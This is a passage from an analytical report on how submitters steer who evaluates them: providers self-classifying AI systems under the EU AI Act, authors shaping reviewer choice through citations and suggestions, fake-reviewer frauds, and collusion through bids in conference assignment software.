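- does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never qualify. For any other system, the provider assesses whether it qualifies, and nobody has to approve that assessment before the system goes on sale. The provider's description of the system therefore matters a great deal. Software that sorts incoming job applications by language looks like a procedural tool, while software that ranks the candidates does not. A provider whose product does something in between has an incentive to describe it as procedural.

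The exemption spares a provider the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, detailed technical documentation and human oversight. It often makes little difference to outside scrutiny, because the Act lets providers of most listed systems check their own compliance even when the systems are high-risk. The main exception is biometrics, where the provider of a high-risk system needs an outside assessor if it has not fully applied the relevant EU standards, and can usually choose that assessor.

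A national market surveillance authority can overrule the provider only after the provider has labelled the system. If the authority has good reason to doubt the label, it can evaluate the system and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. It can also fine a provider that deliberately misclassified a system to avoid them. Providers can therefore steer their own evaluation under the Act, and the effectiveness of the check depends on whether authorities notice doubtful cases.

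To help authorities, the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to document why they consider a system exempt from the high-risk rules and to register it in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, keeping the documentation, and delaying the high-risk rules, which the Act had scheduled for August 2026. Without registration, an authority might not learn that an exempted system exists until someone complained or something went wrong. Anyone relying on the exemption should check the current text for the registration requirement and the date the high-risk rules take effect.

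## Citations that lead journal editors to reviewers

Journal editors often need reviewers for papers on subjects they don't know well. In *Editorial Insights*, Bellemare describes how he found reviewers as one of the two editors of *Food Policy*, which publishes agricultural economics. If he knew a topic extremely well, the title or abstract brought two or three names to mind. For most other papers, he went straight to the reference list.

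Bellemare's post warns younger researchers about reference lists that don help an editor find reviewers. When a paper cites only Krugman, Stiglitz and other famous economists, he assumes they are too busy and doesn't ask them. He may instead ask another editor for names or use a keyword search tool. If a month passes without a second reviewer, he may turn to a graduate student who works on something related. These reviewers tend to know less about the topic, and the sceptical ones need more convincing that the paper is worth publishing. So even an author who doesn't want to manipulate the choice of reviewer has a reason to consider whom the references will lead an editor to.

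Gastel (2010), in *How Are Peer Reviewers Chosen?*, told researchers that editors commonly find reviewers in a submission's reference list. BioMed Central, an open-access publisher, also sends its editors to the reference list, yet it strongly advises them against using reviewers whom authors suggest without being asked. Authors choose their references too, but a reference has to serve some purpose in the paper, and readers can see when it doesn't. A friend's name is therefore more conspicuous in a bibliography than on a submission form.

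### What the search tools use

Elsevier's Find Reviewers tool starts with 1,000 researchers who have published similar papers. It removes anyone who has written with the manuscript's authors in the past three years, then ranks the rest to produce 100 candidates. *Find reviewers using Scopus in Editorial Manager* lists eight ranking signals, and a citation in the manuscript is not one of them. Editors can still go directly to the cited authors. *Recap and recent enhancements to Find Reviewers* (Genova and Stoop, 2023) announced a trial feature called "Referenced Authors", which lists the people a manuscript cites along with their reviewing history.

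Elsevier also gives editors a reason to prefer cited authors as reviewers. Stoop (2022), in *I know they are out there, but please help me find them!*, counts them among the candidates with a "special connection" who may be more likely to accept an invitation or to report on time. If so, a citation could both bring a name to the editor's attention and make that person more willing to review. Elsevier's guide *Making the best use of Find Reviewers* says that researchers whose papers the journal has just accepted are up to 75% more likely to agree, but it gives no figure for cited authors.

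The same tool also offers editors the author's keywords and subject classifications as ready-made search terms. According to the guide, the search does not account for plurals or synonyms, so an author who enters "food subsidy" instead of "food subsidies" could bring up different people unless the editor refines the search.

Some other tools appear to ignore references. Clarivate's *Web of Science Reviewer Locator* requires a title, an abstract and the journal's name, and has no field for references or keywords. Editors can run it inside ScholarOne, a common submission system, where it returns up to 30 names, according to Silverchair's *Reviewer Locator*. An undated Springer Nature page, *How does Reviewer Finder intend to help?*, says the publisher's tool uses the title, abstract, keywords and authors' names to find people whose publications most resemble the author's. Springer Nature now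 advertises an AI-powered search of more than 6 million profiles, but its page *Finding reviewers* doesn't list what the search uses.

At the other extreme, some software uses a manuscript's references to find candidate reviewers. DeSci Labs' *Faster Peer Review Starts with Smarter Reviewer Matching* describes a commercial tool that automatically adds researchers who wrote the manuscript's key references to the pool of candidates. *Finding Article Reviewers*, from the British health research platform NIHR Open Research, describes an algorithm that scans the article and its reference list. Authors can then choose from the reviewers it finds and suggest them to the editorial team.

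### Two things a citation might do

Citing someone might make an editor more likely to invite them to review the paper, and it might make them review it more favorably. In the gain formula from the first section, the higher chance of an invitation is steering, while the more favorable review is persuasion aimed at one evaluator.

Citing an expert can make the expert both more likely to review the paper and more lenient, and these two effects reinforce each other. Suppose a paper has one reviewer and a 10% chance of going to a certain expert, who would approve it 60% of the time, while anyone else would approve it 50% of the time. Citing the expert raises the chance of getting them to 30% and makes them five percentage points more likely to approve. The paper's overall chance of approval rises from 51% to 54.5%. Steering adds two points and leniency adds the other 1.5. Without steering, the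 same leniency would have added only half a point, because the expert would seldom have seen the paper.

When an author deliberately praises the work of someone who may review the paper, researchers call it "referee baiting" or "flattery citation." It is hard to tell how many authors do this. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) mentions a survey in which over 40% of authors said they would add unnecessary citations before submitting to a journal known for demanding them. Those authors wanted to please a journal, not a reviewer, but their answers show that many researchers are willing to pad a bibliography.

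An author can also leave out a critic's work to keep the editor from coming across the critic's name. This can backfire if the critic gets the paper anyway, since the critic is best placed to notice the omission. In a study of a machine learning conference, Stelmakh and colleagues checked 63 cases in which a paper went to a reviewer it didn't cite. In three of them, the reviewer complained, with good reason, that the paper should have cited their work.

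### Are cited reviewers kinder?

Stelmakh and colleagues studied two conferences where authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. ICML 2020, on machine learning, had 4,991 submissions, and EC 2021, on economics and computation, had 496. Papers that suit a conference may cite more of its reviewers, so the researchers compared the scores that cited and uncited reviewers gave the same paper before any discussion. Cited reviewers may also be more senior or more expert, so the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's expertise, seniority and stated interest in the paper. In two of their three analyses, they also removed papers that an uncited reviewer had fairly criticised for ignoring the reviewer's own work.

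At EC, reviewers cited in a paper scored it 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale than uncited reviewers did (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). At ICML, which used a six-point scale, the difference was 0.16 points (0.05 to 0.27) in the larger analysis. In a stricter comparison, which matched reviewers on every measured characteristic, the difference was 0.42 points (0.10 to 0.73), but that comparison covered only 60 papers.

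These advantages are small for any one paper. An extra point from one reviewer improved a paper's position in the ranking by 11% on average. A rise of 0.23 points is roughly equivalent to a one-in-four chance of an extra point, so by this measure a citation improves the position by 2% or 3%. That could still decide a borderline case at conferences that accept about a fifth of submissions.

Stelmakh and colleagues caution that cited reviewers might be more lenient for some reason their data did not capture. One such reason could be a shared approach to the subject. Li found that grant reviewers favour their own area, and authors tend to cite people who work the way they do. A reviewer's stated expertise and interest would only partly reflect this shared approach.

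They discuss an earlier study by Beverly and Allman that tested for such explanations. At a 2010 conference on internet measurement, long papers that cited more members of the programme committee did better, with a correlation of 0.21. Beverly and Allman then counted citations to people who had served on the 2009 committee but not the 2010 one, and so had no say in the decisions. For these citations, the correlation was 0.13. The difference may reflect bias, but with only 109 long papers it could be chance.

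In *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, Barnett (2025) analysed 37,332 reviews from four journals that use the publisher F1000's system. About two-thirds of the reviews came from its main journal, *F1000Research*. These journals publish a paper before inviting reviewers, who sign their reports. Reviewers can approve the paper, approve it with reservations or not approve it, and authors can respond with a revised version. Barnett compared reviewers of the same version of the same paper, and analysed first versions separately from later ones.

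Barnett reports odds ratios that compare cited reviewers with uncited ones. The odds of approval are the chance that a reviewer fully approves the paper divided by the chance that they don't, and a ratio above 1 means that cited reviewers had higher odds. For first versions the ratio was 0.84, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.03, so a citation brought no detectable gain. Cited reviewers approved 46% of the time and uncited ones 51%. For later versions the ratio was 1.61 (1.16 to 2.23), and cited reviewers approved 60% of the time, compared with 48% for uncited ones. Barnett used 99.4% intervals instead of the usual, narrower 95% ones because he ran eight tests.

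Citations in version 1 are a better test of referee baiting than citations added in version 2, because the journal did not tell authors who their reviewers were until the first reports appeared. By version 2, the author can cite a reviewer who has already read the paper. That citation comes too late to have brought in the reviewer, so any benefit comes from persuading the reviewer or trading the citation for a favorable review.

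Some reviewers do appear to trade approval for citations. Barnett found 441 reviews in which the reviewer was not cited in version 1 and mentioned their own articles in the report. When version 2 cited them, 92% of these reviewers approved it, compared with 76% when it did not. One of the study's own referees objected that an author who adds the citation has probably accepted the reviewer's other suggestions too, and that those changes may have led to the approval. Barnett replied that authors who resist suggestions receive just as many requests for citations as compliant ones. This doesn't resolve the objection for the 441 reviews, because all of those reviewers had mentioned their own articles and the comparison is between authors who added a citation and authors who didn't. The 16-point gap therefore probably overstates the effect of the citation alone.

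Version 1 was not a perfectly blind test either. Until mid-2024, F1000 asked authors to propose their own reviewers. F1000's *How to find peer reviewers* (2023) required five names and recommended looking for them among the people the paper cites. Staff vetted the names and sent the invitations, so authors couldn't be sure who would review the paper, but they often had a good idea. If authors mostly proposed people they expected to be sympathetic, cited and uncited reviewers would be about equally lenient, and comparing them could miss a real effect of citation.

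This is one plausible reason why the two studies disagree, since software assigned most of the reviewers at ICML and EC. Another is that Stelmakh and colleagues adjusted for how well each reviewer knew the topic, while Barnett checked only reviewers' publication counts and countries. Cited reviewers probably know the subject better and may find more faults, as specialist patent examiners seem to, which could cancel out any leniency towards papers that cite them.

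Two other explanations for the disagreement are weaker. One is that F1000's reviewers sign their reports, which might discourage favouritism. But they also signed their reports on later versions, where citations were associated with approval, and Barnett found that the published reviews received only about 1.2 views a year, so few people would notice favouritism. The other is that, as Barnett told a referee, Stelmakh and colleagues had matched their data without using a matched analysis. This is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because their main method used the differences between scores for the same paper.

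### Does a citation bring an invitation?

Neither study settles this, because both cover only reviewers who had already received the paper. The evidence that citing researchers leads editors to invite them comes mostly from editors' testimony and publishers' descriptions of their tools. It shows that editors look for reviewers in reference lists, but not how often they would have invited the same people without the citations.

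An editor may choose a reviewer whom a paper cites without having used its reference list. The software that assigned reviewers at ICML did not use citations, yet 30% of submissions cited at least one of their reviewers. People who work on the same topic cite each other, so any process that finds experts will find some of the people in the references.

Citations clearly affected the choice of reviewers at the EC 2021 conference, because researchers arranged for them to. The researchers, one of whom was a programme chair, needed more cited reviewers for their study, so they set the assignment software to favour reviewers whom a paper cited, as long as the usual measures of fit did not suffer. In total, 58% of submissions had at least one cited reviewer. An author who knew the rule could have influenced who reviewed a paper by citing members of the reviewer pool.

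At the F1000 journals, only 13% of reviews came from someone the paper cited, despite the publisher's advice to authors. Barnett's method missed some citations, but most reviewers probably still came from outside the reference list. This may not be true at a journal where the editor starts with the references, as Bellemare did. An experiment could measure the effect by giving editors the same manuscript with different reference lists and recording whom they would invite.

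One added citation is unlikely to affect who reviews a paper. The typical article in Barnett's data cited 24 papers, most of which probably had several authors. Cambridge University Press says that editors often have to find ten or more potential reviewers to secure a couple of reviews, so an author can't count on getting a particular reviewer. An author has more influence over the pool as a whole, because a bibliography full of sympathetic researchers, with a rival group left out, changes most of the names that an editor without expertise in the subject will see.

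Bellemare calls it "really risky" to cite people because they like your work, or to omit them because they don't, since editors who know the literature often notice. He is probably right about those editors, but he relies on the reference list to find reviewers for topics he doesn't know well, where he is least likely to notice that a prominent critic is missing. Conflict-of-interest checks can flag a cited friend who has recently published with the author, but they can't reveal an omission. An editor can also search for reviewers by the submission's title and abstract, using a tool such as Clarivate's, which may find the critic even if the author didn't cite them.

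## Reviewers suggested by authors, real and invented

A citation indirectly puts a name in front of an editor. Many journals also ask authors on the submission form which reviewers they want and which they want to avoid. The biochemist Jennifer Nyborg said in 2014 that most of the journals she submitted to requested at least five names, according to *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*, a *Nature* investigation reprinted by *Scientific American*.

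Journals ask authors to suggest reviewers because editors struggle to find people who are both qualified and willing. *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2010) quotes an assistant editor at the *British Medical Journal* who argued that authors often know better than editors whom to ask, and that their suggestions would introduce a general journal to young researchers it had never used. Authors can also have honest reasons for asking to exclude reviewers. Small Pond Science's *Non-preferred reviewers and editorial discretion* (2018) mentions researchers who believed that a rival lab had delayed their paper while rushing out its own, and others who have an enemy in the field.

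Editors use the names in different ways. Moore, Neilson and Siegel (2011), in *Effect of Recommendations from Reviewers Suggested or Excluded by Authors*, found that editors at the *Journal of the American Society of Nephrology* assigned a suggested reviewer to 70% of the manuscripts that came with suggestions. Robert Lindsay, an editor of *Osteoporosis International*, told *Nature* that he often used suggestions to rule people out, because authors had named relatives, departmental colleagues and their own students. At a journal like his, suggesting someone may make them less likely to be asked to review the paper.

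### Kinder reviews of similar quality

Two studies from 2006 compared reviewers suggested by authors with reviewers found by editors. In *Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication*, Schroter, Tite and colleagues collected 788 reviews of 329 manuscripts at ten medical journals, including the *BMJ*. Every manuscript had at least one reviewer of each kind. If the editor had not picked anyone from the author's list, an administrator requested an extra review from the first person on it. Two trained raters, who didn't know whether the author or the editor had proposed the reviewer, then scored each review from 1 to 5 on points such as whether its comments were backed by evidence.

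Reviewers suggested by authors and reviewers chosen by editors wrote about equally good reviews, with average scores of 2.58 and 2.64. But the suggested reviewers recommended acceptance more often (57% of the time, against 46%) and rejection less often (13%, against 24%).

Wager, Parkin and Tamber (2006), in *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?*, found the same pattern at BioMed Central's medical journals, where authors had to suggest four reviewers and reviewers signed their reports. They compared reviews of 100 submissions, each with one reviewer suggested by the authors and one chosen by the editors. The reviews were again similar in quality. In the first round, 47 of the suggested reviewers recommended acceptance, compared with 35 of those chosen by editors. After the authors had responded to the reviews, 65 and 66 did. A lenient first review may therefore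 matter less at a journal that lets authors revise, although it could still save a paper from early rejection.

Bornmann and Daniel studied *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, which publishes its reviewers' comments but keeps their formal ratings private. They analysed 1,145 reviews of 552 manuscripts, using each paper's later citations to adjust for its quality, and concluded that reviewers chosen by editors rated papers 30% to 42% less favourably than reviewers suggested by authors. Those percentages come from a model of the odds of a worse rating. The average recommendations were closer, at 2.40 for editors' choices and 2.27 for suggested reviewers on a four-point scale where 1 is best. For 135 manuscripts with one reviewer of each kind, the two made the same recommendation 67% of the time. The suggested reviewer was kinder in 22% of cases and harsher in 11%.

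*Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) reports the biggest gap, based on 7,965 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE* from 2011 and 2012. The journal accepted 89% of papers when authors had suggested all the reviewers and 67% when editors had found them all. But these were different papers, and the editors decided whose suggestions to follow. Suggested reviewers' scores were 0.36 points higher across all papers but only 0.22 points higher when both kinds of reviewer judged the same paper, so some of the gap is probably due to differences between the papers. At JASN, the difference on the same manuscript was small enough to be due to chance.

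*PLOS ONE* is also the exception on review quality. Its editors rated reports from reviewers whom authors had suggested slightly lower, but unlike the raters in the two 2006 studies, they knew which reviewers they had found themselves.

Moore and colleagues found that reviewers at JASN were kinder to a manuscript when its author had suggested them. The same people didn't seem lenient when they reviewed other manuscripts for the journal. Authors apparently find someone who will like a particular paper, whereas patent applicants who steer their applications look for an examiner who grants a lot of patents.

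A reviewer suggested by an author could be favourable because they are a friend, or because they are an expert who sees the value of the work. Schroter and colleagues think expertise is the more plausible explanation. Moore and colleagues add a third, that people favour research that agrees with their own. They cite an experiment in which psychologists who supported a certain therapy were more likely to recommend a fictitious manuscript if it reported that the therapy worked. This fits Li's finding that grant reviewers favour their own area. None of the studies of suggested reviewers can separate these three explanations.

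A kinder review helps the author only if the editor acts on it. In the study of ten medical journals, suggested reviewers and other reviewers disagreed about 106 manuscripts, and the final decision matched the suggested reviewers' recommendations in 54 cases. Schroter and colleagues call this evenly balanced, but it also gives no sign that editors discounted the suggested reviewers' opinions. Editors at two BioMed Central journals seem to have done so. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* reports that other reviewers' recommendations predicted the final decision at those journals better than suggested reviewers' recommendations did.

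### Keeping critics out

Authors ask to exclude reviewers much less often than they suggest them. At JASN, 73% of manuscripts came with suggestions and 21% with exclusions. Editors are free to ignore an exclusion, and at JASN they assigned an unwanted reviewer to a quarter of the manuscripts that had named one. At *PLOS ONE* they invited one for 78 of 1,902 such manuscripts, or 4%. *Suggesting reviewers*, a guide by a journal editor, says that editors occasionally use reviewers whom authors oppose, citing Fox and colleagues' (2017) study of an ecology journal among other research. *Nature*'s publisher said in 2014 that it usually honoured requests to exclude up to three people or labs.

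Authors were on the whole right about their critics, judging by cases in which editors ignored a request to exclude a reviewer. At JASN, the excluded reviewer was harsher than the others on the same manuscript 42.5% of the time and kinder 25% of the time. As with suggested reviewers, the difference didn't extend to how they reviewed papers in general. At *PLOS ONE*, excluded reviewers scored papers 0.80 points lower than the editors' choices did. That is almost four times the advantage of a suggested reviewer, though the comparison covers only 42 papers. Moore and colleagues suggest that authors may be better at predicting who will be overly critical than who will be overly supportive.

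How much excluding a reviewer helps is less certain. *Reviewers Can Help Get Your Paper Published* (Grimm, 2005) describes a study of 228 submissions to the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*. The journal's editor, Lowell Goldsmith, found that the odds of acceptance were twice as high when authors had excluded a reviewer. He suggested that authors know who would be hostile to their work.

Doubling the odds would raise a paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to 67%. If a single reviewer decided each paper and the critic always rejected, then by the gain formula the critic would have needed a one-in-four chance of getting the paper for the exclusion to make this much difference. Real critics are less consistent and rarely decide alone, so the exclusions probably explain only part of Goldsmith's result. R. Brian Haynes, who edited two clinical journals, offered Grimm another explanation: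 established researchers may be both bolder about excluding people and better at getting papers accepted. At JASN, Moore and colleagues found no detectable difference in final decisions when an excluded reviewer took part, but they had only about 40 such reviews.

### Authors who reviewed their own papers

Honest suggestions help authors only a little on average. At *PLOS ONE*, suggested reviewers wrote 24% of reviews. If those reviewers were 11 percentage points more likely than others to recommend acceptance, as at the medical journals, suggestions would raise the average chance of a favourable recommendation from 46% to just under 49%. An author who secretly writes the review can guarantee that it is favourable.

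Hyung-In Moon, a medicinal-plant researcher in South Korea, suggested reviewers whose e-mail addresses led back to him or his colleagues. Some of the names belonged to real scientists and others were made up. Claudiu Supuran, who edited the *Journal of Enzyme Inhibition and Medicinal Chemistry*, noticed that Moon's reviews often arrived within 24 hours. When Supuran confronted him in 2012, Moon admitted to writing many of them. The publisher, Informa, retracted 28 papers across several journals.

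Moon's method worked because journals trusted the contact details supplied with a submission. ScholarOne, the submission system involved in his case, e-mailed each invited reviewer a login. Whoever received the message could sign in under the name the author had supplied, without further proof of identity. An editor might confirm that a suggested reviewer was a real expert with no ties to the author, yet still send the invitation to an e-mail address that the author controlled.

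Peter Chen, an engineer in Taiwan, was at the centre of a larger scheme that exploited the same weakness. In May 2013 an author told the editor of SAGE's *Journal of Vibration and Control* that two supposed reviewers had contacted him from Gmail accounts. SAGE wrote to the institutional addresses of the scientists whose names they had used, and one replied that he didn't work in the field. Over 14 months, investigators traced 130 suspicious accounts. They found authors who reviewed and cited each other at an unusual rate, and some reviews that took only a few minutes.

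SAGE announced in July 2014 that it was retracting 60 papers. Physics Today's *Peer-review fraud cited in retraction of 60 academic papers* (2014) reports SAGE's statement that Chen had reviewed his own work under an alias at least once. For most of the 60, the journal had originally used only author-nominated reviewers. A single independent reviewer would have made the scheme much less reliable.

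In August 2015 Springer, one of the largest publishers, announced that it was retracting 64 papers from ten journals. According to Vence's *Another Mass Retraction*, the publisher began investigating after an editor noticed irregularities in the reviewers authors had suggested. In April 2017 Springer retracted another 107 papers, all from the journal *Tumor Biology*, because of fake reviews.

Later that year Elsevier said it would retract 26 papers from six journals, most of them with the same corresponding author in Iran. The news site Retraction Watch reports that two journals had alerted Elsevier when they couldn't validate the addresses of suggested reviewers. One of the retracted papers had relied on three positive reports, all from accounts the authors had supplied. By then, publishers had known about the problem for at least three years. People have since used false identities to review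 at AI conferences too.

### Real reviewers with hidden ties

Checking an e-mail address doesn't help if the reviewer is a real person with a reason to favor the author. At *Cureus*, a large medical journal, a resident in New Jersey invited his wife to review his papers without disclosing that they were married. The journal retracted five papers in 2021.

In July 2025, Frontiers began retracting 122 articles from five journals after a reader noticed undisclosed conflicts of interest in the review of one paper. The publisher described a network of about 35 authors and linked it to more than 4,000 articles at seven other publishers, according to Retraction Watch's *Frontiers to retract 122 articles*. A commenter on the website PubPeer identified papers whose authors and reviewers had published together. One of these reviewers also edited the collection that included the paper they had reviewed,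 and handled several other papers in it as editor.

The accounts of the Frontiers case contain no claim that the authors suggested these reviewers. An editor who belongs to the network can choose a friendly reviewer whatever the submission contains, so this is not steering. It would be steering if an author picked a collection to reach its editor. The retraction notices do not settle whether any author did this, since Frontiers could not establish whether all the authors, editors and reviewers knew about the misconduct.

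Special issues run by guest editors, where a journal hands a collection of papers to an outside editor, are especially vulnerable to this kind of arrangement. Elsevier's *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* has retracted 120 special-issue papers since June 2026 for what it calls "systematic, coordinated, and widespread manipulation" of peer review. Nearly all appeared in 2024 and 2025. The journal published almost 5,000 articles in 2023 and more than 9,600 in 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*. The publisher Hindawi suspended its special issues in 2023 because of manipulated reviews, during a period when it retracted more than 10,000 papers.

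Elsevier has not explained who chose the reviewers for the 120 papers. It has tightened its checks on guest editors, which would make sense if some of them were involved. If so, barring authors from suggesting reviewers would have done little to prevent the manipulation.

### Checking the names or refusing them

Publishers responded to the early frauds mainly by checking identities. Springer said in 2015 that its staff would increasingly check reviewers' credentials, and that some journals might require an institutional e-mail address. Elsevier began merging reviewers' accounts across journals to expose false ones, and added ORCID, a system that gives each researcher a unique number. These checks make impersonation harder but also inconvenience honest reviewers. A retired materials scientist who still reviewed papers asked, in a comment on Retraction Watch's article about the Elsevier case,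 whether he should be excluded for having only an ordinary e-mail address.

A journal has to look at relationships to catch a real reviewer with a conflict of interest. Frontiers says its AI screening system now verifies the conflict-of-interest statements of reviewers and editors. Past co-authorship is the easiest tie to detect, but it is a crude test. One reader objected in a comment on the Frontiers article that physicists who study gravitational waves publish with dozens or hundreds of colleagues, so a strict rule against co-authors would leave few competent reviewers. Such a rule would also miss friends who have never published together.

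Some journals have stopped letting authors suggest reviewers. *PLOS ONE* stopped in 2014, and *Cureus* followed in August 2025, citing potential conflicts of interest. *Cureus* told suggested reviewers that anything they submitted after 28 August would count only as "advisory feedback". Its authors now name five colleagues or mentors as "Advisers", who comment on the paper without formally reviewing it.

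In *Embattled journal Cureus halts peer reviewer suggestions* (2025), the metascientist Hilda Bastian told Retraction Watch that this was a "backward step" which increased the risk of bias. Adrian Barnett, who ran the study of cited reviewers at F1000's journals, asked whether the actual reviewers would see the advisers' comments. If the reviewers or the editor see them, an author's friends can still influence the decision. *Cureus* did not answer questions about the advisers' role.

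Journals have good reasons to keep letting authors suggest reviewers. Suggested reviewers generally write reviews of about the same quality as other reviewers do, and journals are short of reviewers. Elsevier defended the practice in 2017 by saying that people with the expertise, time and willingness to review are hard to find. Moore and colleagues recommended that JASN keep it because the journal's editors reach their own decisions instead of adding up reviewers' votes. Letting authors exclude reviewers can also protect them from a rival or someone with a grudge.

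Suggesting a reviewer is also more open than steering the choice with a citation or a well-chosen keyword. The editor knows whom the author wants and can allow for that or, like Lindsay, avoid that person. If a journal stops taking suggestions, authors can still cite the reviewers they want, and the editor may not realise why.

Journals can limit the damage by never relying on an author's list alone. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises publishers, gave this advice in 2014, and Elsevier recommends that every accepted paper have additional reviewers whom the author did not suggest. Bornmann and Daniel would pair a suggested reviewer with at least two whom the editor found. Wager and colleagues, who were more concerned that some authors would get kinder panels than others, proposed that journals use the same proportion of suggested reviewers for every paper.

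## Conference assignment software and collusion through bids, 2010 to 2026

A journal editor can look into each reviewer an author suggests, but the organisers of a large computer science conference receive all their papers at one deadline and have a few days to find reviewers for them. AAAI's 2026 conference received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the previous year's number, and its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). ICML 2026 had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

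In its first round, AAAI 2026 had to match 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers, which makes about 559 million possible pairs, far too many to handle manually. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assignment software finished each round in under 30 minutes. Machine learning conferences began using programs of this kind in the early 2010s, with the Toronto Paper Matching System.

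### How the software assigns reviewers

The software first gives each pair of paper and reviewer a content score between 0 and 1. In the first round, AAAI 2026 based this score on text similarity alone. In the second round, the organisers gave text similarity a weight of 70% and the match between subject areas 30%, because they found that text similarity missed some information about subject areas.

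Reviewers then browse titles and abstracts, usually filtered by subject, and place their bids. AAAI 2026 combined the bid with the content score as follows:

*s* = *c*^*k*

Here *c* is the content score, *s* is the final similarity score, and the exponent *k* depends on the bid: 0.25 for "eager", 0.4 for "willing", 0.67 for "in a pinch", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". Because *c* is at most 1, a smaller exponent gives a higher score. An eager bid raises a content score of 0.1 to 0.56, so a reviewer who has published almost nothing relevant can outrank a much better match who didn't bid. A "not willing" bid lowers a content score of 0.9 to 0.12.

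The software also rules out pairs with a conflict of interest, such as a reviewer who works with one of the authors. Finally, it looks for the assignment that makes this total as large as possible:

Σ *x* × *s*

The sum runs over every paper-reviewer pair, and *x* is 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 otherwise. Each paper must get a fixed number of reviewers, and no reviewer may get more than a set number of papers. AAAI 2025 used this method. AAAI 2026 added randomness and penalties for suspicious patterns, but the simpler version shows more clearly how a bid can affect the assignment.

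Suppose a conference has two papers and two reviewers, each paper needs one reviewer, and each reviewer takes one paper. The content scores are:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If nobody bids, giving A to Reviewer 1 and B to Reviewer 2 yields a total of 1.30, and the reverse yields 1.00, so A goes to Reviewer 1, the expert on it. But if Reviewer 2 is a friend of A's author and bids "eager" on A, Reviewer 2's score for A rises from 0.40 to about 0.80. The reverse assignment then totals 1.40, and the friend gets A, although neither paper's content has changed.

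Reviewer 1 could have kept paper A by bidding "eager" on it too, which would have raised the total for the original assignment to about 1.45. Reviewer 2 could then have regained A by marking B "not willing", because the software would have had no other paper to give Reviewer 2. Refusing papers is less effective at a real conference, where other reviewers can take them. But many submissions receive very few positive bids (Xing and Brian, 2026, *Looking for Bidding Teammates*), so an accomplice often has little competition.

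Bids largely determine which papers reviewers get. More than half of the 16,010 AAAI 2026 reviewers who made at least one positive bid received only papers they had bid on, even after the organisers had made the assignment software harder to manipulate.

### What the author contributes

A bid comes from a reviewer, not from the submission, so it isn't a selection signal in the sense used so far. An author can still influence who reviews a paper, without changing the paper, by telling an accomplice to bid on it. Reviewers at these conferences normally don't see authors' names, but the accomplice can find the paper by its title or submission number, and might be able to find it by topic if the topic is unusual enough.

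The accomplice often wants something in return. Conferences recruit many reviewers from among the authors, so two reviewers can each have a paper under review and bid on the other's. A collusion ring can do the same with more people.

An honest title can also attract hostile reviewers. In "torpedo reviewing", reviewers bid on papers they dislike in order to reject them. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, quote a 2008 warning that two or three hostile people out of hundreds of reviewers could block a new line of research by bidding on every paper about it. Authors can ask a journal editor to exclude a known critic, but when software makes the assignment, a critic with no formal conflict of interest may only have to click "eager" to be assigned the paper.

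### How collusion came to light

The first big public case was in computer architecture. In June 2019 Huixiang Chen, a doctoral student at the University of Florida, died by suicide shortly before the ISCA conference, where he was due to have a paper. His death led to allegations that people had interfered with the paper's review, according to Retraction Watch's *After grad student suicide, misconduct findings, university suspends professor* (2021). A first investigation found no tangible evidence of wrongdoing. In January 2020 an anonymous blogger published confidential details of the review process.

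The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which co-sponsored ISCA, hired lawyers and forensic experts, who spent over 800 hours on the case. ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) reports that several people had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores. They had also colluded to support a submission by asking others to draft messages for the conference's review system. The harshest penalty was a 15-year ban from publishing with ACM or reviewing for it.

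ACM's findings concern what people did after the papers had reviewers, and do not cover bidding. Evidence about bids came from a 2020 blog post by T. N. Vijaykumar, a computer architecture researcher, about possible organised fraud in the field. Jecmen and colleagues quote a passage from it about another ACM research community, where investigators had found that committee members and authors "colluded to bid and push for each other's papers".

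In November 2020 Vijaykumar alleged organised fraud in the ongoing reviewing for ASPLOS, another computer architecture conference. The two chairs replied that reviewers had not been able to bid that year. They had made or overseen every assignment themselves, and each paper had at least five reviewers from the committee. They acknowledged that one friendly reviewer could still get a borderline paper accepted, but thought it would be much harder to get two or three friendly reviewers. One of the chairs told Retraction Watch that the committee had neither the means nor the authority to find out whether the alleged fraud was real. Abolishing bids removes this way of choosing a reviewer, but two people could not make or oversee all the assignments for 22,000 papers.

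Michael Littman, who had helped to run large AI conferences, warned in 2021 that the problem extended to AI. He described a ring at an unnamed conference whose members shared the titles of their papers, hid their conflicts of interest and bid on each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. These early reports show that rings existed in at least two fields, but not how many papers benefited.

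### How far one bid can reach

Researchers have had to study bid manipulation through simulations, because conferences rarely publish their bids. Jecmen and colleagues reconstructed text similarities for 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers from ICLR 2018 and simulated honest bids that resembled bids at a real conference. A fifth of the honest reviewers didn't bid, half bid on a few papers and the rest bid on many. One dishonest reviewer then bid for a single target paper and against all the others.

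Without bidding, reviewers outside the top four by text similarity had little chance of being assigned the target paper, and the eighth-ranked reviewer never got it. With dishonest bids, the eighth-ranked reviewer got it every time and the hundredth-ranked reviewer got it more than a quarter of the time. These figures are averages over 50 target papers.

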